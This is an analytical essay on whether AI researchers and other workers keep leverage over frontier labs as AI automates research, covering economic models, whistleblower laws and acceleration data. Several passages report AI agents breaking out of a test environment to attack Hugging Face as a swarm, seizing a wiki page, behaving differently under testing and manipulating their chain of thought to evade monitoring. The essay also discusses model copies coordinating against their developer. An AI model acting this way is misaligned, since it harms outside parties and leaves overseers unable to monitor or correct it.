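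But researchers could miss most of this peak. Automating one task changes how much a company gains from automating the others, so Gans and Goldfarb expect companies to automate several at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also predicts that companies will automate neighbouring steps together, because each handoff between people and machines adds to their costs. A lab might jump from six automated steps to ten, and so never lose more than one project to a four-week absence.

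Pascual Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) shows the abrupt fall at the end most clearly. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work and that computing power will grow without limit. People who can do an essential task that AI can't are scarce, so they earn extra. If computing power is plentiful when AI learns the last such task, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. For example, if $50 of computing could replace an hour of a researcher's work, the company would lose only $50 for each hour the researcher stayed away. If computing power is scarce, companies automate a task only when they have enough chips to make it worthwhile, and pay changes gradually.

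Pay may also fall well before AI takes over the last task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them by displacing workers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises their fastest scenario, in which AI can do everything after five years but wages start to collapse in the third. Something similar could happen in a lab if researchers who lost their old tasks could all do the remaining one and had to compete for it. Korinek and Suh also describe a case in which a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers lose out. That seems closer to AI research, where a few people already earn far more than their colleagues. If enough hard tasks always remain for people, wages in their model keep rising forever instead of collapsing.

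The value of the last human step depends on whether a lab can make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that it can't do so easily. In the simplest version of their model, a company with unlimited output from every task but one can still produce only as much as that one task allows. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites evidence of such bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, from a study he co-wrote.

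In Benjamin Jones's own model, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of the research tasks people do now would speed up progress at most fourfold. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225-fold. This limit is much higher than the tenfold speed-up in the ten-step example because the lab in his model spends the money it saves on hiring more people for the remaining tasks. He assumes the lab can hire them at the going wage, which a frontier lab can't easily do when so few people have the skill it needs.

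The last bottleneck may also be equipment rather than people. Benjamin Jones points out that physics needs particle accelerators however clever the physicists are. AI research needs chips to run experiments. If the lab in the example had to wait three weeks for chips on every project, each project would take four weeks instead of one after nine steps were automated. The lab would then lose at most one project during a four-week absence.

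Jones and Tonetti also assume that people never take back a task once machines do it. Their model therefore rules out what happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where human experts become essential again because OpenBrain stops trusting its AI.

### Who loses their leverage first

Lovely expects researchers to lose their leverage before anyone else. AI companies are trying to automate their own research first, so researchers would be the first to become unnecessary, and the resulting AI could then learn to do everyone else's work. Researchers can also be the last people able to hold AI companies back, as they are sometimes described, because they can delay this process by refusing to improve the AI. An accountant who goes on strike can put pressure on an employer, but can't slow down the research that will make accountants unnecessary.

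Other people could still stop the research after that, by withholding something else it needs:

| Group | What they can withhold | What would end their leverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Better algorithms and the choice of experiments | AI that does all AI research |
| Data-centre workers | Repairs, power and cooling | Robots that can maintain the buildings |
| Chip makers | New chips | Automated factories and supply chains |
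| Officials | Carrying out laws and orders | AI systems that do the work of government |
| Soldiers | Armed force | Autonomous weapons that obey a leader |

Data-centre workers and chip makers do physical work, which will probably take longer to automate. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but matching people at every task would take significant technical progress. If chip makers stopped work, labs could keep using the chips they had, and would fall behind only as they missed out on new ones. A walkout at a data centre could do damage sooner, as equipment failed, but electricians and technicians are easier to replace than the people who make the most advanced chips.

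Officials and soldiers have a different kind of leverage. They hardly affect how fast a lab works, but a government needs them to enforce an order to stop, and anyone trying to seize power needs their cooperation. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers took power but handed it back to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. Rulers who could replace the people who refused to cooperate might not have had to give up power.

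Soldiers could lose this leverage before machines have replaced most of them. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, so Forethought argues that even a partly automated army would be dangerous. If automating AI research puts millions of automated researchers to work on robots and weapons, data-centre workers and soldiers may also become replaceable soon after human researchers do. The time everyone else has to react depends on the length of that gap, which nobody knows.

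### Whether safety researchers have any leverage to lose

The people who worry about losing leverage are often safety researchers, and a common objection is that they never had any. If a company's whole safety team resigned, the company could go on making its models more capable at nearly the same speed, so by the formula, the team has almost no labour leverage. On this view, companies fund safety research mainly to please their leading capabilities researchers, whom they can't do without. Automating safety research would then make little difference to anyone's leverage. Researchers would lose leverage only when AI could replace the leading capabilities researchers, and by then it would be too late to start applying pressure.

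The objection is mostly right about labour leverage, but safety researchers can still have some indirectly, through capabilities researchers. Many capabilities researchers care about safety, and if they would leave a company that neglected it, the company has a reason to listen to its safety team. But the safety team loses that influence when AI replaces the capabilities researchers, even if AI still can't do the safety team's own work.

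Safety researchers can also talk to journalists or advise lawyers who are suing AI companies. These are real ways to apply pressure, but they don't show that the researchers have labour leverage.

A stronger reply is that safety research may be the hardest part to automate, for the same reason that OpenBrain needs human experts in the slowdown ending. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. Safety researchers could then be doing the last human step, with the leverage described in the ten-step example. But a company could skip the safety check and run the other nine steps without people. A law requiring human approval before a company could use a new model would make the check much harder to skip.

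## The case that some of their power remains

Researchers may keep some power even after machines can do their work just as well and withholding it no longer puts pressure on the company. They may still know things that their employer wants to keep quiet. The company may also keep some of them to check AI systems it does not fully trust. Laws and contracts can give staff rights that do not depend on how useful they are. The AI systems that replace researchers might also refuse some orders, as people would.

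### What insiders can still disclose

An employee who heard a chief executive order something dangerous can testify about it even if AI now does that employee's job. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4 after most of the staff have stopped being useful. A researcher who leaves on the day AI takes over the last task still knows which warnings the company had received and what it did about them. But this knowledge goes out of date, and a company that has since built three new models can say that the old warnings no longer apply.

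The main objection is that automation reduces how much researchers see. When AI systems run the experiments and write up the results, staff may have no reason to look at either. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because AI is cheaper than people and works faster when it doesn't have to wait for them. Researchers could stay on the payroll and know little more than the company's customers do.

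A small group can also keep a secret more easily than a large one. Suppose each person who knows about some misconduct has a 1% chance of disclosing it, whatever the others do. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| People who know | Chance that at least one discloses it |
|---|---|
| 300 | 95% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 3% |

In reality, one person who speaks out may encourage others. But the company chooses who stays in the small group and will probably choose people it trusts, so the true chance for three people could be well below 3%.

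Journalists, auditors and regulators learn a lot about the company from its staff, and they would all lose that source at the same time. A regulator can demand reports, but if AI systems keep the logs, analyse them and draft the reports, whoever controls those systems also controls what the regulator reads. An official who suspects something is missing needs an insider who knows where to look.

Some information would still get out. Lawyers and account managers see what a company promises its customers, and they may keep their jobs longer than researchers do. AI systems that act on other people's computers also leave traces there. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that evidence emerged in September 2026 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. A secret loyalty that a chief executive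 trains into a model might leave no traces outside the company until the model acts on it. Insiders are hardest to replace as a source for that kind of misconduct, but automation also makes it easier to hide from them.

### People who check the AI's work

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving people a larger part in its plans for automated research than it had eight months earlier. In October 2025 Altman had announced the goal of a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, which Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, explained as AI that can handle entire research projects by itself. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that by March 2028 a significant fraction of OpenAI's research may be "done by AI systems in tandem with our own researchers", and that "Entirely automating everything is not the future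 we want." In September 2026 OpenAI described its target for March 2028 as an automated researcher that can work under human supervision.

These statements can all be true, since AI could do all the research while people supervise it, but they imply very different amounts of leverage. If AI does a significant fraction of the research, people can refuse to do the rest, but if it does everything under supervision, they can withhold only their approval. Kahn takes the March 2028 target to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, which would leave people with little more than their approval to withhold.

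The power to approve models could still matter a lot. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. This is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If so, people who can establish that a model is safe to use would be working on the bottleneck.

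That need may last longer than the need for people to help AI finish its work. OpenAI found that in the six months before September 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Much of that help will become unnecessary as the agents improve. But more capable agents are also better at hiding their actions, so the need to check for deception could grow.

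OpenAI has already slowed down because it did not trust its systems enough. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. But OpenAI used more computing power on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. A checker who refuses to approve one model may therefore hurt the company much less than the 59% fall suggests, because the company can use the chips for other models. That other work was presumably less valuable, or OpenAI would have been doing it already, so the company would still lose something from the refusal.

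Human checking can also turn into a formality. Suppose a lab's AI systems produce 1,000 research results a day, and a person needs an hour to check one properly. A hundred people working eight hours each can check 800, or 80%. If output grows tenfold, the same people can check only 8%. The lab could preserve some human leverage by hiring many more checkers or slowing down. It could also let AI do the checking, or let people approve results they haven't read, and competition pushes companies towards these two cheaper options. In chess, people who overrule a strong program now usually make its play worse, and managers may come to think that overruling AI makes research worse too.

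Nothing obliges OpenAI to keep working in tandem with people. It changed how it described its goal within eight months, and could change it again if a competitor dropped human checks and moved ahead. Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that every company must meet before it continues development. If those standards required human checks, people would keep the job of checking even after managers stopped seeing the need for it.

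### What the law gives AI whistleblowers

Long after an employer stops needing someone's work, it can still punish them for speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

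Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out a more general problem in an open letter that June. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers the employees feared were not illegal. An important test of any newer law is therefore whether it protects someone who warns of a danger when no law has been broken.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | From when |
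|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or violations of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No whistleblower section | – | – | The rest of the act applies from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or violations of SB 315 | Attorney General's hotline, or an anonymous channel inside large companies | January 1, 2027 |
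| European Union, AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies | Breaches of the AI Act | EU AI Office | Channel open since November 2025, protection from retaliation from August 2, 2026 |
| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a substantial danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | No date, since it is only a proposal |

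#### California

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to the definition on FindLaw, the incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

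That definition leaves out many dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, notes that it excludes a cyberattack or murder that a person directs the model to commit, however large the scale. An employee who found that a chief executive was making a model secretly loyal to himself might therefore not qualify, unless the plan also broke a law. Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a company's false statements about its safety practices.

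It is also unclear who counts as managing these risks. LawAI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. It says a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. Early drafts included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 applies only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI could find only two companies publicly known to have done so, OpenAI and xAI.

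For those who qualify, the protection is fairly strong. According to the text on FindLaw, once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can block the punishment while the case continues. Large companies must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

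Automation would weaken this protection without any change to the law. A company that dismissed a whistleblower along with the rest of the team could argue that AI now does the team's work, and a court might well accept that as a legitimate reason. If AI took over managing safety risks, fewer people would qualify for protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in three days. A whistleblower's own lawsuit could cost the company more. LawAI also warns that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. An employee could therefore report such a danger under the rules and keep their job without the report changing anything.

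#### New York and Illinois

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns. The amended act, signed in March 2026, has no such section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Still, AI staff in New York may have better protection than those in California, because New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and warnings about substantial dangers to public health or safety. LawAI notes that the law can cover a warning about a risk of significant harm to even one person.

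Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* shows that Illinois largely copied California's approach, including its narrow definition of who may report a danger. The whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, but large companies don't have to publish a safety framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so employees will have fewer violations to report during 2027. Once the audits begin, they could help employees as well as regulators, because an auditor who already knows the company can check what a whistleblower says.

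#### The European Union

The EU lets more kinds of people report, but its protection covers a narrower kind of report. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure channel through which people with a professional connection to an AI company can write to the EU's AI Office, anonymously if they wish. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to explain what it has done within three months. Until August 2, 2026, whistleblowers relied mainly on confidentiality. From that date, the EU's general protection against retaliation extends to reports about breaches of the AI Act. Reports would achieve little if the AI Office could not act on them. Its enforcement powers start on the same date, which the EU kept when it delayed other parts of the act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces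 New Rules*.

#### The federal bill

The broadest proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody broke a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that existing law might not have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. Under the bill, the employee would need only to reasonably believe that the company was failing to deal with such a danger.

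The bill also covers former employees and contractors, which would matter more after automation, when many of the people who know how a company behaved may no longer work there. No contract could take these rights away or force a whistleblower into private arbitration. A whistleblower who won a case would get the job back and twice the lost pay. A researcher who earned $500,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $1 million plus interest. The money would still be useful after automation, even if there was no longer a real job to return to.

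The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the bill's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress could also weaken the existing protections. A draft bill from the same month would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such an override included the states' whistleblower rules and Congress passed no good replacement, AI staff would be worse off.

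Neither California's law nor the federal bill covers disclosures to journalists. Both would protect someone who took the memo about Agent-4 to the authorities, but not someone who leaked it to the *New York Times*. This limits information leverage, because officials can keep a report private, and a company often has more to fear from public anger than from a private report.

### Rights won by agreement

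Staff can also negotiate rights that the law doesn't give them. The Google DeepMind employees who voted to unionise, for example, want a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Once AI can do the work, employees can still use such a right to avoid taking part in a project they object to, but their refusal no longer delays it.

Other rights would keep more of their value. Staff could ask for access to the results of safety tests, permission to criticise the company in public, and a guarantee that they would keep their vested shares if they criticised it. They could also ask the company to pay the people who judge risks in cash instead of shares. None of these rights depends on an employee's contribution to research. The company could still end staff access to test results through redundancies, unless the agreement also gave access to former staff or an outside auditor.

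The main objection is that a company can break an agreement when it no longer fears the other side, as Google's unfulfilled promise of an ethics board for DeepMind shows. A written contract is harder to break than a promise, because a former employee can sue to enforce it. But suing a rich company is slow and expensive, and the company may prefer paying damages to honoring the contract. An agreement therefore works best when outsiders can easily tell that it has been broken. A journalist can easily find out that a company has stopped letting an auditor in, but not that it has started to ignore its employees' advice.

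### AI workers that refuse

The AI systems that replace researchers could take over their role as a restraint on the company. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This extends La Boétie's argument about obedience from people to AI systems.

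An AI workforce could be harder to get around than a human one. A chief executive with 1,000 employees may need to find only five who will go along with a plan. If every copy of a model has the same values, asking a different copy doesn't help. But a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, and the chief executive could also split the plan into tasks that look harmless separately.

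Refusing an order is much easier for AI systems than bargaining with the company. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, they could talk to each other, trust that they would still want the same thing the next day, and take their skills elsewhere. If a copy of a model makes demands, the company can shut it down and start another from a saved version that knows nothing about the dispute. The copies would need to win over each new one through a channel the company couldn't close. An AI with a grievance might do better to persuade some well-known bloggers to call for a boycott, but then its leverage would depend on people.

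The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a swarm, according to Kahn, so copies of a model can already work together in ways their developer doesn't want. That doesn't give them lasting leverage, because a successful campaign against the company would give it a reason to make the next model more obedient. Many people would support that change, since an AI that could force a company to back down for a good reason could also do it for a bad one.

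Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may openly decline to take part in something, but should not deceive or sabotage the people it works for. For now, it should also rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission. Claude might therefore provide the same check as an employee who refuses an order, but not the same check as one who then reports it to a regulator. A chief executive whose model refused could switch to another model without anyone outside the company finding out.

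The hardest objection to answer is that whoever trains the model chooses what it refuses. A company can retrain a model that refuses its instructions, or build one without the values that lead it to refuse. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company says it has some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution. If AI does all the research, a leader would need AI's help to build a more obedient model, and the existing model might refuse. But that refusal would not stop a leader who had kept an older or less restricted model that would help.

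Training may also fail to produce the refusals a company sincerely wants. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but, as Pachocki acknowledges, did other things that went against the spirit of the values they had learned. A seizure of power would also be a new situation for a model, so a refusal in a test is only limited evidence that it would refuse in a real attempt.

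### What has to be arranged before automation

Insiders will know damaging things about their companies whether or not anyone prepares for it. Companies will probably also pay people to check new AI systems for a while, because a system that misbehaves can harm the company itself. But neither source of power is certain to last. Insiders' knowledge goes out of date, and a company can stop checking when it becomes confident in its AI or falls behind a competitor.

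Researchers have to win contractual rights while their employer still needs them. While they still train AI systems, they also have to decide what those systems will refuse, and they have to help outsiders test for those refusals. If they wait until AI trains its own successors, the few people in charge will decide what the systems refuse.

Legislators can pass a whistleblower law at any time, since their power does not come from doing AI research. But passing it early has an advantage, because researchers can now tell legislators what to protect and can threaten to leave companies that lobby against the law. If it passes after AI has taken over the research, it might protect people who no longer see anything worth reporting. A legal right for some employees and outside auditors to see how a company trains and uses its strongest models may therefore be worth more than stronger protection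 against dismissal, since it would still give them information they could check and disclose.

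## How far AI has replaced researchers so far

How long researchers have to win such rights depends on how far AI has already replaced them. The most useful number would be the share of research speed a lab would lose if its staff left, the first term in the formula for labour leverage. No frontier company appears to have published it. Companies publish how much their staff use AI, how often AI finishes a task and how fast their models improve. All of these measures could rise a lot without a company becoming any less dependent on its researchers.

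A lab could estimate the missing number without a strike by comparing how much its AI systems achieve over a holiday, when few people are there to direct them, with how much they achieve in a normal week.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI has come closest to measuring how far AI has replaced researchers, using a hypothetical question about coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

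If a team of ten would shrink to six to keep its agents, it values six people with agents as much as ten without. The agents therefore make each person worth about 1.7 people without agents (10 ÷ 6). That is a big gain, but far from enough to make the team unnecessary. If agents made each person worth ten, the team should be willing to give up 90% of its people.

People may be reluctant to say they would trade away colleagues, so the true figure could be higher. The question is also about losing the agents, whereas a walkout would remove the people. If agents and people each achieve little without the other, whichever group is removed will seem indispensable.

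### What agents do at OpenAI

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. But running time is a poor measure of work done, because an agent can spend eight hours on something an experienced person would solve in twenty minutes, or finish a day's work in a few minutes.

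Spending has grown even faster. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 a day to $23,000. Part of the increase comes from more expensive models and changes in how the agents work. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes the same rapid growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median researcher's use, measured by the text AI produced for them, rose more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Greater use may not mean much more research, since a researcher can leave four agents running overnight and throw away three of the results.

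Success rates say more about replacement. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. It updated the method for the November comparison. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over to the agents, and OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed. The table overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understates it if they now hand over harder work.

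Even with a 46% success rate, almost every long project still needs people. If a project requires five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, an agent that completes each one 46% of the time will complete all five about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). Retrying after a failure improves those odds, but only if someone or something notices the failure.

Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

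In one case, agents have visibly taken over work people used to do, though those people apparently kept their jobs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't think they are asking people elsewhere.

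High-level planning, however, makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. This share may understate their role in planning, since a decision that redirects a month of work may take only two sentences, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account that people set the priorities. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Labs don't usually depend on their interns, so this is little evidence of whether they could do without their senior staff.

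Outsiders can check a small part of this because the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is public. Epoch AI counted the days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced developer could in 24 hours without AI. Such days are still a small share of the total, but a growing one. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long each piece of work would have taken without AI, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

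### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

More code and experiments matter only if they lead to better models. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI, examined whether they did at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, up to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

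The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

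METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors influenced the first months, in late 2025. One candidate is reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. Such an advance can raise test scores quickly without AI having replaced any researchers. But the first reasoning models appeared during METR's baseline period, so they cannot easily explain a later speed-up.

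The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what is holding research back, which would best show how much Anthropic still needs its staff. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

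METR's most important finding for researchers' leverage is that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggest that it could soon.

#### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

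Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, but it said the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

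In early November, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The claim is therefore partly a forecast, and it concerns only the pace of research. A lab could double its pace while still needing all its researchers.

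### What a doubling means for a walkout

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

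*speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)*

With the same chips, tripling the speed of progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates a boost of perhaps ten times, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

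Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, which seems to support this estimate. But people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In November 2025, the median estimate among Anthropic's heaviest users was a twofold boost, and Hjalmar Wijk, quoted on LessWrong by wunan, suspected that even this was too high. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small.

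AI can also speed up a task by more than it increases the value of a researcher's work. METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it without AI might have taken days, but the researcher might never have bothered. This could be one reason Anthropic's staff report a boost of twelve while the trade-off OpenAI's researchers would accept implies only 1.7.

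Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025. It started a larger trial that August but considers the results unreliable, because more developers declined to take part in a study that would make them work without AI (METR 2026).

Even a reliable figure of ten would leave open what happens when the researchers leave. AI might have made each of them ten times as productive, in which case the work stops without them. Or it might do nine tenths of the work without needing anyone, in which case most of the work continues. Cotra's formula gives the loss for these cases and some in between, if the supply of chips stays the same:

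| Share of the lab's labour that AI could supply without people | Speed of algorithmic progress lost in a walkout |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The same tenfold boost is compatible with every row of the table, but METR's finding about fully autonomous contributions suggests that Anthropic is still nearer the top than the bottom. Cotra also describes the boost as researchers living through ten days for every day outside, which means AI is multiplying their labour rather than replacing it. The formula probably also understates the loss because it assumes AI can make up for any missing work, whereas in the ten-step example a single step that only people can do is enough to stop everything.

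### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

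The 88% figure shows that people are still involved, but not how much the company would lose without them. A person who types one sentence of guidance presumably counts the same as one who rewrites half the code. The steady index is better evidence, since it measures results.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October account. Kavukcuoglu may have been referring to newer models, or may have counted help that Google's measurements leave out.

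### What the models still do badly

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own employees' work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ a lot in useful work. This is a reason for caution about METR's estimate, because the public evidence for it is mostly benchmark scores.

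In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Because of this last weakness, a lab that lets AI judge which research to keep could throw away its staff's best work, so it still needs people who can recognize better research.

The models did better at a narrower job. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

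Epoch's employees study the AI industry and don't train frontier models, so the results may not carry over to OpenAI or Anthropic. Those companies also have stronger unreleased models. But choosing an original approach and recognising an important result are also a large part of what labs pay their best researchers for.

### Why the accounts differ

Some of the disagreement between the companies comes from measuring different things. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, while only about 12% of Google's code changes go through without a person. OpenAI counts only tasks that a researcher decided to hand over, while Google counts all changes to its code, so both figures could be true of the same lab.

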